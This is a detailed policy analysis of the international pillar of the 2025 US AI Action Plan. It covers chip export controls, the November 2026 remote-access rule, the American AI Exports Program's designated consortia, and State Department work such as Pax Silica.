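# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the International Pillar of America's AI Action Plan

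## The third pillar: sell AI to allies, deny it to rivals

President Donald Trump's White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan recommends what federal agencies should do about artificial intelligence, in three parts called pillars. The first two deal with AI companies, energy and data centres inside the United States. The third, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", covers which countries should get American AI, which should not, and whose rules should govern the technology. Trump turned some of the recommendations into formal instructions the same day by signing three executive orders, which CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* matches to parts of the plan. One of them, Executive Order 14320, created a programme for exporting American AI.

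The Commerce Department is responsible for most of the third pillar's work. It promotes American business and, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces export controls, which forbid the sale of sensitive technology abroad or require a licence for it. The State Department conducts American diplomacy. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee oversees the State Department, considers its nominees and handles treaties, so the committee's influence over the third pillar depends heavily on how much of that work the White House gave to State.

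On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so official papers from late 2026 use the new terms. The order borrows the definition of artificial intelligence already in the United States Code, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. It does not adopt the usual industry meaning of superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. An "SI chip" in a late-2026 regulation is therefore the same thing as an "AI chip" in a 2025 one.

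The order leaves existing documents unchanged (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026), so the AI Action Plan keeps its title. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Usage is still mixed. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on the State Department's web page for Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains. Congress may ignore the change, as Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised it would.

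### What the White House recommends, and to whom

The law firm Davis Polk counts about 16 recommendations in the third pillar, out of more than 100 in the whole plan. The White House puts the total at "over 90", a figure that Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* repeats. The table below follows the White House text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI policy documents.

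| Subject | Recommendation | Agencies named | Role for State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to allies | Gather industry proposals for full-stack export packages, select some and help close the deals | Commerce; then State, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group and three trade and finance agencies | Supporting |
| Governance bodies | Use American influence in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence | State, Commerce | Joint lead |
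| Chip-control enforcement | Explore features that verify where a chip is | Commerce, Office of Science and Technology Policy, National Security Council | None |
| | Work with intelligence officials to find where chips leak, and monitor buyers there | Commerce | None |
| Chipmaking equipment | Write controls on component sub-systems | Commerce | None |
| Alignment with allies | Develop and share measures to protect technology, including in universities | Commerce, State, with three other bodies | Joint lead |
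| | Write a technology diplomacy plan for a global AI alliance | State, with Commerce, Defense and Energy | Sole lead |
| | Expand controls among groups of willing countries | None | None |
| | Get allies to adopt American export controls and keep adversaries out of their defence suppliers | Commerce, Defense | None |
| Frontier models | Test the most capable models for national-security risks | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce | None |
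| | Look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' AI used in the American economy | CAISI, national-security agencies | None |
| | Recruit leading AI researchers | Commerce, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies | None |
| | Build and update evaluations | CAISI, national-security agencies | None |
| Biosecurity | Make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers | None | None |
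| | Set up data sharing among those suppliers | Office of Science and Technology Policy | None |
| | Build and update evaluations (the same sentence as above) | CAISI, national-security agencies | None |

State appears in four of the sixteen rows, and Commerce, counting its institutes, appears in thirteen. State leads only one task alone, the technology diplomacy plan, which should work out how to induce key allies to adopt export controls like America's. The plan responds to concern about "backfilling", where a foreign firm sells an adversary what American firms may not. The White House proposes to penalize allies who backfill through secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology.

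The Action Plan divides the work oddly. State writes the plan for bringing allies into line, but Commerce and Defense are assigned to get them to adopt American controls. The biosecurity section calls work with allies "essential" to spread screening abroad, but none of its three recommendations gives diplomats anything to do. The governance item is clearer. The White House wants State and Commerce to push back from inside the United Nations, the G7, the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies, which it says have produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, some of them under the influence of Chinese companies.

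### The reasoning behind the pillar

The White House never lays its case out step by step, but the text rests on three claims:

1. Countries that adopt American AI become tied to American standards.
2. Where American firms leave demand unmet, rivals will meet it.
3. The United States can sell computing power ("compute") widely and still keep it from adversaries.

Selling AI to allies is compatible with denying it to rivals if all of these assumptions hold. But if compute leaks, any sale to a partner could also supply China.

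The main goal is to set global standards. The administration's web page *AI Action Plan* states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". In the White House (2025) announcement, Marco Rubio, then both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, spoke of ensuring "that the world continues to run on American technology". Suppose a health ministry buys a whole bundle, renting an American cloud, running an American model on it and training its staff on software built around that model. The ministry would largely adopt its suppliers' formats and security practices, and to leave it would have to replace several layers at once.

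But a country can adopt one layer of American AI without the others, since a chip does not determine which model runs on it. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that June, warned that chip sales to Chinese firms could help them train better models, build stronger cloud platforms and sell Chinese AI infrastructure to third countries. American hardware would then help spread Chinese standards. Trust is another difficulty. In September 2026 industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a bill on tracking chips. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), they argued that even the impression of deepening government control over American technology does harm, because it feeds a belief that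 American products "cannot be trusted". The groups had a commercial interest in defeating the bill, but a foreign government could easily reason the same way. The claim that selling American AI spreads American standards is plausible, but the third pillar's text offers no example of a country that changed its standards after buying it, so for now the claim is mostly an assertion.

The White House says that failing to supply willing countries would be "an unforced error" that sends them to America's rivals. For chips, the 2026 evidence runs against this. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American production for the year would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or one to two per cent as many. He puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times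 the power of Huawei's best, a gap that could reach seventeen times by 2027. Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who wants stricter controls, and a weak Huawei suits his argument, but executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly complained of chip shortages. Any chips Huawei exports have to come out of a home market that is already short, so a government that failed to get American chips in 2026 would have found few Chinese ones to buy instead.

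A developer that releases a model openly can reach users in any country without shipping a chip, and those users can run the model on American hardware. The plan's first pillar says that open models "could become global standards" in some areas of business and in academic research. Huawei's chip output therefore does not limit the spread of Chinese models, and production figures do not measure how many foreign firms and ministries use them. Chinese laboratories also have a cheap way to stay competitive through what Feith calls distillation attacks, in which they systematically query an American model and train their own on its answers. The White House described the problem in an April 2026 memo, but Feith said in June that it had taken no action. The warning about rivals filling the gap is therefore more convincing for models than for chips, although the third pillar's policy tools mostly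 concern chips.

### Chip controls from July 2025 to autumn 2026

The remaining claim is that America can sell compute to many buyers and still keep it from China. One point in the claim's favour is that America and a few allies hold near-monopolies on critical steps in making advanced chips, so controls can focus on a limited number of points. Feith thinks controls aimed at these steps have worked. His clearest example is American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 over the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. That coordination has helped keep China from producing frontier chips at scale. But a chip can change hands after it is sold, and a Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from chips in Malaysia or Virginia.

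In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and placed controls on the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make a trained model work). An exception, described in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, would have let companies located and headquartered in listed allied countries receive chips. Industry and partner governments protested. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and the replacement took eighteen months.

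The delay seems to have created a loophole. Since 2022 American controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese firms wherever those firms were. The Biden administration folded these restrictions into the Diffusion Rule, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it apparently stopped enforcing the restrictions too. As Feith reads it, Chinese firms in China still could not buy Blackwells, Nvidia's leading generation of chips, but their subsidiaries in Singapore or Malaysia could buy servers full of them. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that such sales need a licence.

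Policy on direct sales to China also changed. In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July, the month it released the AI Action Plan, it allowed them. In December it approved exports of the H200, which is older than the Blackwell but far more capable than anything China can make in quantity. Trump kept saying that Blackwells were off limits.

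The H200 decision seems to have had little effect so far. Commerce attached fairly strict licensing terms, and no H200s had reached China by April 2026. Roll Call reports that the department granted licences in May, and that Nvidia got less than one per cent of its second-quarter data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China. American restraint probably doesn't explain all of this. Feith suspects that some officials in Beijing want Chinese laboratories to depend on Huawei, and that some buyers are waiting for Blackwells or have already obtained better chips by other routes.

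His overall verdict, eleven months after the plan, was that its policies on denying compute, controlling chipmaking equipment and aligning allies "haven't yet been realized". The particulars are worth having:

- Additions to the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties that need a licence to buy American technology, were on course for their lowest number in a decade. Commerce had also drafted an Affiliates Rule to cover companies at least half owned by a listed firm, and the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation.
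- China was still buying large amounts of chipmaking equipment, from American firms through gaps in the rules and from Dutch and Japanese firms that face looser ones. Talks with those allies had not produced results.
- Smugglers had moved the equivalent of somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted servers to China by way of Malaysia.

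The smuggling estimate spans a very wide range, as one would expect for a hidden trade. Feith takes the smuggling as a sign that the controls are having an effect, since nobody goes to such trouble for chips they can buy at home. He is probably right, but smuggling is also what one would expect if some of the many chips sold in Southeast Asia were being diverted. The White House rejects the criticism. In September its spokesman Kush Desai called the administration's controls "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

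### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its replacement in mid-November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. It came into force on 19 November. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

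The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concerns rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large volume of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, and linked data centres count as one. The data centre can be in any country, because the restrictions depend on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based. They are therefore much broader than Johnson (2026) suggested in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, which described them as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

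An operator cannot avoid the rule by taking on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, because the change of use itself requires a licence. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. BIS will judge applications case by case and may approve many of them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, on the ground that they pose less of a threat.

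A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports. Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower standing in the export-control system. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, a gap that Feith had raised in June. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including the exception for allied companies and the controls on model weights, which ends the uncertainty about how much of that rule still applied.

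On paper, the administration has now dealt with renting, purchases by Chinese subsidiaries and part of the foundry problem. The rule's main provisions do not address chipmaking equipment or the slow pace of Entity List additions. Whether the rule will keep compute out of Chinese hands depends on which licences BIS grants and how well BIS can track who rents what. There is no evidence yet on either, because the rule has been in force for a few weeks.

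It has already changed how the United States sells AI abroad. The White House offered American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", but a Malaysian or Brazilian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same country without one. This serves the aim of spreading American cloud services, though it will suit governments less well if they want their own firms to own the data centres. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so the State Department need not be consulted.

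## The full-stack export package

The White House wants American companies to offer foreign buyers a complete AI system, from the chips to the finished software. Section 3 of Executive Order 14320, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), calls such an offer a full-stack package and gives it five layers:

1. AI hardware such as chips and servers, together with data-centre storage, cloud services and networking
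2. data pipelines, which collect and prepare data, and systems for labelling it
3. AI models and systems
4. security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems
5. applications for specific uses, such as education, health care or agriculture

Companies apply in groups, called consortia. Besides describing the five layers, a consortium must name the countries or regional blocs it wants to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help it would like. The proposal must comply with American export controls, rules on investing abroad and policies on who may use the technology. Companies must also report how much of the hardware comes from American factories, though the order sets no minimum. Section 3 does not require them to show that they need the government's help.

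The Secretary of Commerce decides which packages to accept, a step known as designation. He must first consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but he does not need their agreement.

### Why sell a bundle

Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, has argued for selling American AI as a package because governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggle to find their way through everything the American industry sells, while Chinese companies offer turnkey packages that are easy to understand. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports his argument in *Promoting the Stack* and points out a tension with the AI Action Plan's goal of having allies build on American technology, since a country that buys everything, including the applications, has little left to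 build.

Dean Ball, the order's main staff author, who has since left government, gives a different reason in *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, on his site Hyperdimensional. He writes that the order mainly aims to get AI data centres built in other countries, and that it includes the other layers because a data centre can run anybody's models. Washington might lend money for one that ends up running Chinese models, which Ball would count as a strategic loss despite the chip sales.

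He reads the stack as a fairly loose test of whether a company can credibly supply all five layers, alone or with its usual partners. His best example is OpenAI for Countries, which predates the order. In simplified form, Nvidia supplies the chips, Crusoe builds the data centre, Oracle operates it and OpenAI provides the software.

Ball thinks he and the other drafters made a mistake by asking for consortia, and would have let each company apply by itself. Amazon, for instance, works closely with Anthropic, but its cloud also offers models from Anthropic's competitors, so it is unclear whether Amazon would apply as Anthropic's partner or as a cloud company that sells everyone's models. Commerce kept the word "consortium", but its April 2026 rules removed much of the difficulty by letting a consortium have any number of members and letting one company fill several layers and join several consortia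 at once.

### From launch to designation

Commerce launched the programme on 21 October 2025, the last day of the 90 that the order allowed, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It started with a request for information. Among other things, the department asked companies whether it should clarify or expand the definition of the stack, and Ball reports that they were "less than thrilled", since they had expected Commerce to tell them. On 17 November the department extended this phase at industry's request, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* page. (The International Trade Administration is Commerce's export-promotion agency.)

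The call for proposals opened on 1 April 2026, more than five months after the launch, and closed on 30 June. Its terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers the whole stack and does not need a buyer when it applies. Commerce planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 days after that.

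Commerce received 78 applications, according to its 6 July *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026). Under the planned timetable, a complete proposal filed on the last day should have had an answer by late September. Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November, so it missed its target by about two months unless many proposals arrived incomplete.

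Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, and several lead more than one. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake among these lead companies, or "anchor members". Armada (2026), which describes itself as a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", announced that it would also lead a team. Commerce has set no cap, so it could add more consortia. Thirty-three packages is already a lot of options for the governments Kratsios described, which had trouble understanding earlier American offers.

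### The April 2026 rules

The rules are stricter about foreign companies than the order is. An anchor member must be an American company with no foreign parent and some experience selling abroad. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern" or have a majority owner from one. This legal category includes China.

For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. A package below that figure may still qualify, though meeting it does not guarantee designation. Companies must also disclose any hardware-layer product from a country-of-concern supplier, which suggests that Commerce might tolerate some Chinese components.

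An AI model's owner must be at least 51 per cent American. There is an exception for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A foreign one may be included if an American company handles the deployment, security and support. The exception does not cover models from countries of concern, so an American cloud company could offer a French open model but not a Chinese one.

In exceptional cases, Commerce can also let a foreign company supply the models, or the largest share of the hardware, as a "National Champion Enterprise". This applies only to a package that the consortium will sell in that company's home country. The exception is a concession to governments that want one of their own companies in the deal.

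Commerce decides whether each proposal serves the national interest, rather than scoring it. It considers compliance with the programme's rules, the order's policy goals, national-security risks and cybersecurity. Applicants must also identify their foreign competition in each target market. A proposal generally has a stronger case where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and a rival's, although Commerce can designate a package for any market.

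American officials then present a designated package to foreign buyers. The government promises one or more of the following, when officials think it serves American interests:

- introductions to foreign governments and advocacy for particular deals
- a place at the programme's events
- priority review of related export licences
- priority referral to federal lenders, which still apply their own standards

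A designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan, advocacy or a customer, and Commerce can still back a company outside the programme for the same deal. The value of a designation therefore depends largely on how willing officials are to use it.

### Salesforce's package

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, confirmed its designation on 19 November. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'*, describes most of what the company is offering. The table compares this offer with the April rules.

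| Layer | Main rule on suppliers | Salesforce's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | 51% American content presumed sufficient | Hyperforce, its cloud architecture, on American infrastructure |
| Data | No company from a country of concern | Informatica, for data governance |
| Models | Owner at least 51% American, with exceptions | Salesforce's xGen models and other companies' models |
| Security | No company from a country of concern | No product named by Stan |
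| Applications | No company from a country of concern | AI agents on its Agentforce platform |

Salesforce owns Informatica, so most of the named parts are its own products. The company already supports government work in more than 30 countries, and the executive in charge of the bid, Kendall Collins, runs its existing government cloud business. A foreign ministry could probably have bought most of the package without the programme.

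The package is also quite different from what Ball had in mind. He wanted data centres abroad, partly because governments do not like to run critical services on computers in another country. Salesforce is mainly selling software and the cloud it runs on. Commerce said in April that it would interpret the layers "expansively", and Salesforce's designation suggests that it did.

### Deals that cover less than the stack

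On 30 November, Commerce began accepting applications from "on-demand" consortia. Each forms for a single foreign deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires, as the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) explained in March. An on-demand consortium could presumably sell only chips and servers, which is hard to reconcile with section 3 of the order, which requires every proposal to include a full-stack package.

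The pre-set consortia have some of the same freedom. They must be able to supply all five layers, but a customer may buy fewer, so in practice "full-stack" describes what the seller can provide. This makes commercial sense, since a ministry that already has a data centre will not pay for another, but it gives up the protection that Ball wanted. A government could get help to buy American chips and then run Chinese models on them, unless Commerce made American models a condition of the designation. Commerce uses the same selection process for both kinds of consortium, so it could refuse such a deal.

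On 23 November, a week after the designations, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out the terms of a separate chip agreement with Qatar. Through 2028, Commerce will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal includes security requirements for physical access, remote access and customer vetting, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

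The agreement does not appear to belong to the exports programme. Commerce's announcement never mentions the programme, Executive Order 14320 or any consortium. It presents the agreement as a deal between two governments, following the economic partnership that Trump made with Qatar in May 2025 and similar chip deals elsewhere in the region. The agreement also does not meet the definition of a full-stack package, because its announced terms cover only chips and their security, not whose models QAI will run.

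The Qatar agreement is still related to the order. IAPS reads the order as an attempt to generalize the chip deals that the administration made with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. Washington had leverage in those cases because the chips needed export licences. The Qatar agreement continues that older method and, unlike designation, it names a buyer with permission to receive a stated number of chips. An American company that runs one of the Qatari data centres might also lead a designated consortium, but the agreement does not depend on that.

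### Would the companies have made these deals anyway?

If Commerce can arrange a sale of that size without the programme, it is unclear what the programme adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could become a way of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, raised a similar doubt in August in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). American AI companies' distribution channels already seem to work, so companies might accept government help they don't need, or officials might claim credit for sales that would have happened without them.

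On 15 October, a month before its designation, Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement with Britain's tax authority worth up to £2 billion over as long as 15 years, which includes AI-assisted tools for tax staff. Salesforce evidently did not need Commerce's designation to win a very large foreign government contract, though one contract in a rich, friendly country is weak evidence of how it would fare in, say, Kenya.

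American companies could also get diplomatic help before the programme existed. Commerce's Advocacy Center lobbies foreign governments for American bidders in every industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits that work with more than $383 billion of deals since January 2025, all of them before Commerce had designated any package. The total doesn't show how many of those deals would have failed without the lobbying, and a similar total for AI packages would have the same problem.

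Winter-Levy and Tawil's remedy is to treat the programme as economic statecraft, which means directing the government's help to where it serves a foreign-policy purpose. An Institute for Progress report that Winter-Levy co-wrote, *America's AI Exports Program* (March 2026), explains why the government has to choose where to help. It has diplomatic and regulatory tools that companies don't, but it lacks the staff to negotiate in every market, and its money for the programme is modest. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, had given Commerce similar advice in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025). It wanted the programme to open strategically important markets that are hard to enter, and to stay out of partnerships that already work.

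Commerce took some of this advice. It prefers markets where American help could change a buyer's mind, which is close to what the critics want, but it does not require companies to show that a sale would fail without help. In April, *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, in the newsletter Consensus Drift, predicted that "commercial gravity" would pull consortia towards easy markets and "political gravity" would pull them towards deals that well-connected people favour. The April rules allow Commerce to resist both pressures but do not require it to.

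Ball, who raised the question of why companies that already lead the world in building data centres would need Washington, also gives the best reply. Some countries matter strategically, but the market alone will not provide them with AI infrastructure, or will provide it too late. Many governments also want a data centre at home for sensitive work. Small centres are inefficient, but public loans can make them affordable. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht adds that government backing should improve the deals, because Washington wants buyers to keep using American technology for years and gains little from selling them something useless.

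This reply is convincing for a small or poor country that wants its own data centre, but it does much less to justify helping an established software company sell in Europe. Even in the first case, the sums may be too small to matter much. IAPS calculated in 2025 that the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, had over $100 billion of unused capacity. IAPS judged that putting all of this into AI, along with a sister agency's available money, would still not greatly increase the financing open to American companies. Partial loans could still lead an exporter to pick a different country or accept stricter security.

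Licences may be a better source of leverage. IAPS expected the programme to appeal most to companies that need a licence for their sales, since faster review is among the most valuable benefits the government can offer them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November remote-access rule enlarged that group. But the rule mostly exempts American operators, so faster review in the five added countries will chiefly help consortia whose local customers want to own the hardware. Designation could help these consortia substantially, though partly by shortening a delay the government created.

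Neither Stan nor the Free Press Journal mentions a contract signed through the programme, and the Journal notes that selection is not an export contract. Less than three weeks had passed by early December, and governments rarely buy that fast. When contracts come, the most informative will be those in countries where the same companies had previously tried and failed to sell.

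## What the State Department does

Once Commerce designates a package, the State Department has to arrange federal money and diplomatic support for it. Section 4 of Executive Order 14320 assigns the financial work to the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), an interagency body that the Secretary of State chairs. Joe Biden created EDAG by memorandum in June 2024, and a 2019 law on commercial diplomacy describes its work. Trump's order directed the group to focus on AI and allowed officials from the Small Business Administration and the Office of Science and Technology Policy to join.

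The order's text in the Federal Register identifies the available support by statute. The statutes belong to three agencies, all of which Davis Polk names:

| Support | Agency |
|---|---|
| Direct loans and loan guarantees | Export-Import Bank |
| Equity investments, co-financing, political risk insurance and credit guarantees | International Development Finance Corporation |
| Technical assistance and feasibility studies | Trade and Development Agency |

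Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower doesn't. Political risk insurance covers investors against events such as war or expropriation. A feasibility study comes earlier, when a ministry wants to know whether a data centre would work.

State controls none of these three agencies' programmes. As chair of EDAG, it can bring the agencies together and press for a project, but the order calls for their help only as far as the law and their budgets allow. If the Export-Import Bank thinks a foreign buyer won't repay a loan, the Secretary of State can't use EDAG to make the bank lend.

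### The Secretary's six duties

The order also makes the Secretary of State responsible for six tasks, in consultation with EDAG.

| Duty | Public results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop and carry out a unified government strategy for promoting American AI technologies and standards abroad | No published strategy |
| Align technical, financial and diplomatic resources behind designated packages | No announced financing for a package |
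| Coordinate American participation in multilateral initiatives and partnerships with particular countries | Pax Silica; a joint statement with India |
| Help partner countries create rules, data policies and infrastructure that suit American AI | The AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries signed |
| Analyse market access, including technical and regulatory barriers | No published analysis |
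| Work with the Small Business Administration on investment in small American companies | No announced results |

State may have done more in private, and it has a good excuse on the second duty, since Commerce named the first packages only on 16 November. The missing strategy is harder to excuse because it is supposed to guide every other agency and more than sixteen months have passed, though the order set no deadline for it. Senate appropriators seem to want something similar. In their explanatory statement for fiscal year 2027, they call on State to write a strategy that covers Pax Silica, foreign AI technologies and supply chains, and cooperation on economic security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). This is a committee's request and may never become a legal requirement.

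### Pax Silica

State has put most of its visible effort into Pax Silica, a coalition of governments that have agreed to cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Later signatories include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. The European Commission signed for the European Union in June, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

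Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, runs the initiative. He made the department's case as the only witness at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 24 February 2026, described in Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*. Helberg argued that economic security is part of national security because the country that controls AI's industrial foundation "will lead the century". He wanted Pax Silica's members to protect critical infrastructure, align market incentives and anti-dumping measures, and take a "pro-innovation approach to AI policy". In a talk at the Hudson Institute, he divided the AI race into three contests, for the best technology, market share and secure supply chains. He presented Pax Silica as the answer to opponents who use other countries' dependence on their supplies "as a leash".

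Helberg doesn't expect the members to agree on much else. He told Jewish Insider that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies", after a trip that brought Israel and Qatar into the same economic framework for the first time.

Legis1 lists several objections to Pax Silica from the time of the hearing. The administration was courting allies while imposing tariffs on them and talking about taking Greenland, and Politico reported that this made European diplomats and Canada doubt the coalition. Joining also brings a country closer to Washington and may leave it less freedom in dealing with China. Taiwan had not signed, so the coalition did not formally include the home of TSMC, the world's most important chipmaker.

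The objection about tariffs looks weaker now that the European Union has joined, at least as a prediction about who would sign. But signing is a small commitment, because the *Pax Silica Declaration* affirms a commitment to prosperity and economic security and recognizes that reliable supply chains are indispensable, which almost any government could accept.

A second, more specific text is the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners endorsed on 15 November 2026. It sets out two kinds of assets to protect: sensitive technology, including the materials and know-how needed to make it, and infrastructure such as ports, energy and communications networks (Maxwell 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). The ten governments plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.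 Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration covers economic coercion and unauthorized technology transfers but never names China, and that it leaves open how governments will carry out their promises.

The State Department was blunter in August. It had prepared a letter telling 35 countries to choose between the American coalition and a competing Chinese framework, according to *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Those countries had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which was about the benefits of AI, only two months earlier.

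### Money and projects

On 26 March, State announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. State said it hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to the fund. Bureaucracy Times could not find out how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or State had spent.

The fund's first big project is a trade programme, the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project. State announced it on 12 August, with up to $50 million to build a system for checking the origin of AI goods and speeding them through customs, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported. A pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities comes first. The planned system would work roughly as follows:

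1. A shipper supplies cryptographic proof of what a cargo is and where it came from.
2. The platform compares this with manifests, customs declarations and other shipping records.
3. AI software assesses the risk that something is wrong.
4. Qualifying cargo gets faster processing, and inspectors concentrate on the rest.

Customs officers would still decide under their own country's law. Bureaucracy Times asks who could see the commercial data, how a company could correct an error, and what would happen to shippers that don't get trusted status. These are reasonable questions about any such system, and the applicant guidance does not answer all of them.

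If the system works, it could also make chip smuggling harder. Panama is an odd place to begin for that purpose, since the alleged Super Micro scheme ran through Malaysia. Helberg told Bloomberg that he chose Panama after visiting in May and because its government was interested. In its answers to applicants in *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), the State Department asked for plans that also cover other Pax Silica signatories, so the platform could reach busier smuggling routes later.

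The project has moved more slowly than its publicity suggested. In a June interview carried by Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), Helberg was already citing a $50 million package for Panama as one of Pax Silica's "tangible projects". State stopped taking applications on 20 August, and in mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award. The public grant listing gives the programme's total funding as $0, which may be only a clerical matter.

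State has also offered up to $200 million to help sell affordable smartphones with American operating systems in the Indo-Pacific (Quesada, *State Department Launches Edge AI Package Developments*, February 2026). That offer is closer to export promotion than to supply-chain security.

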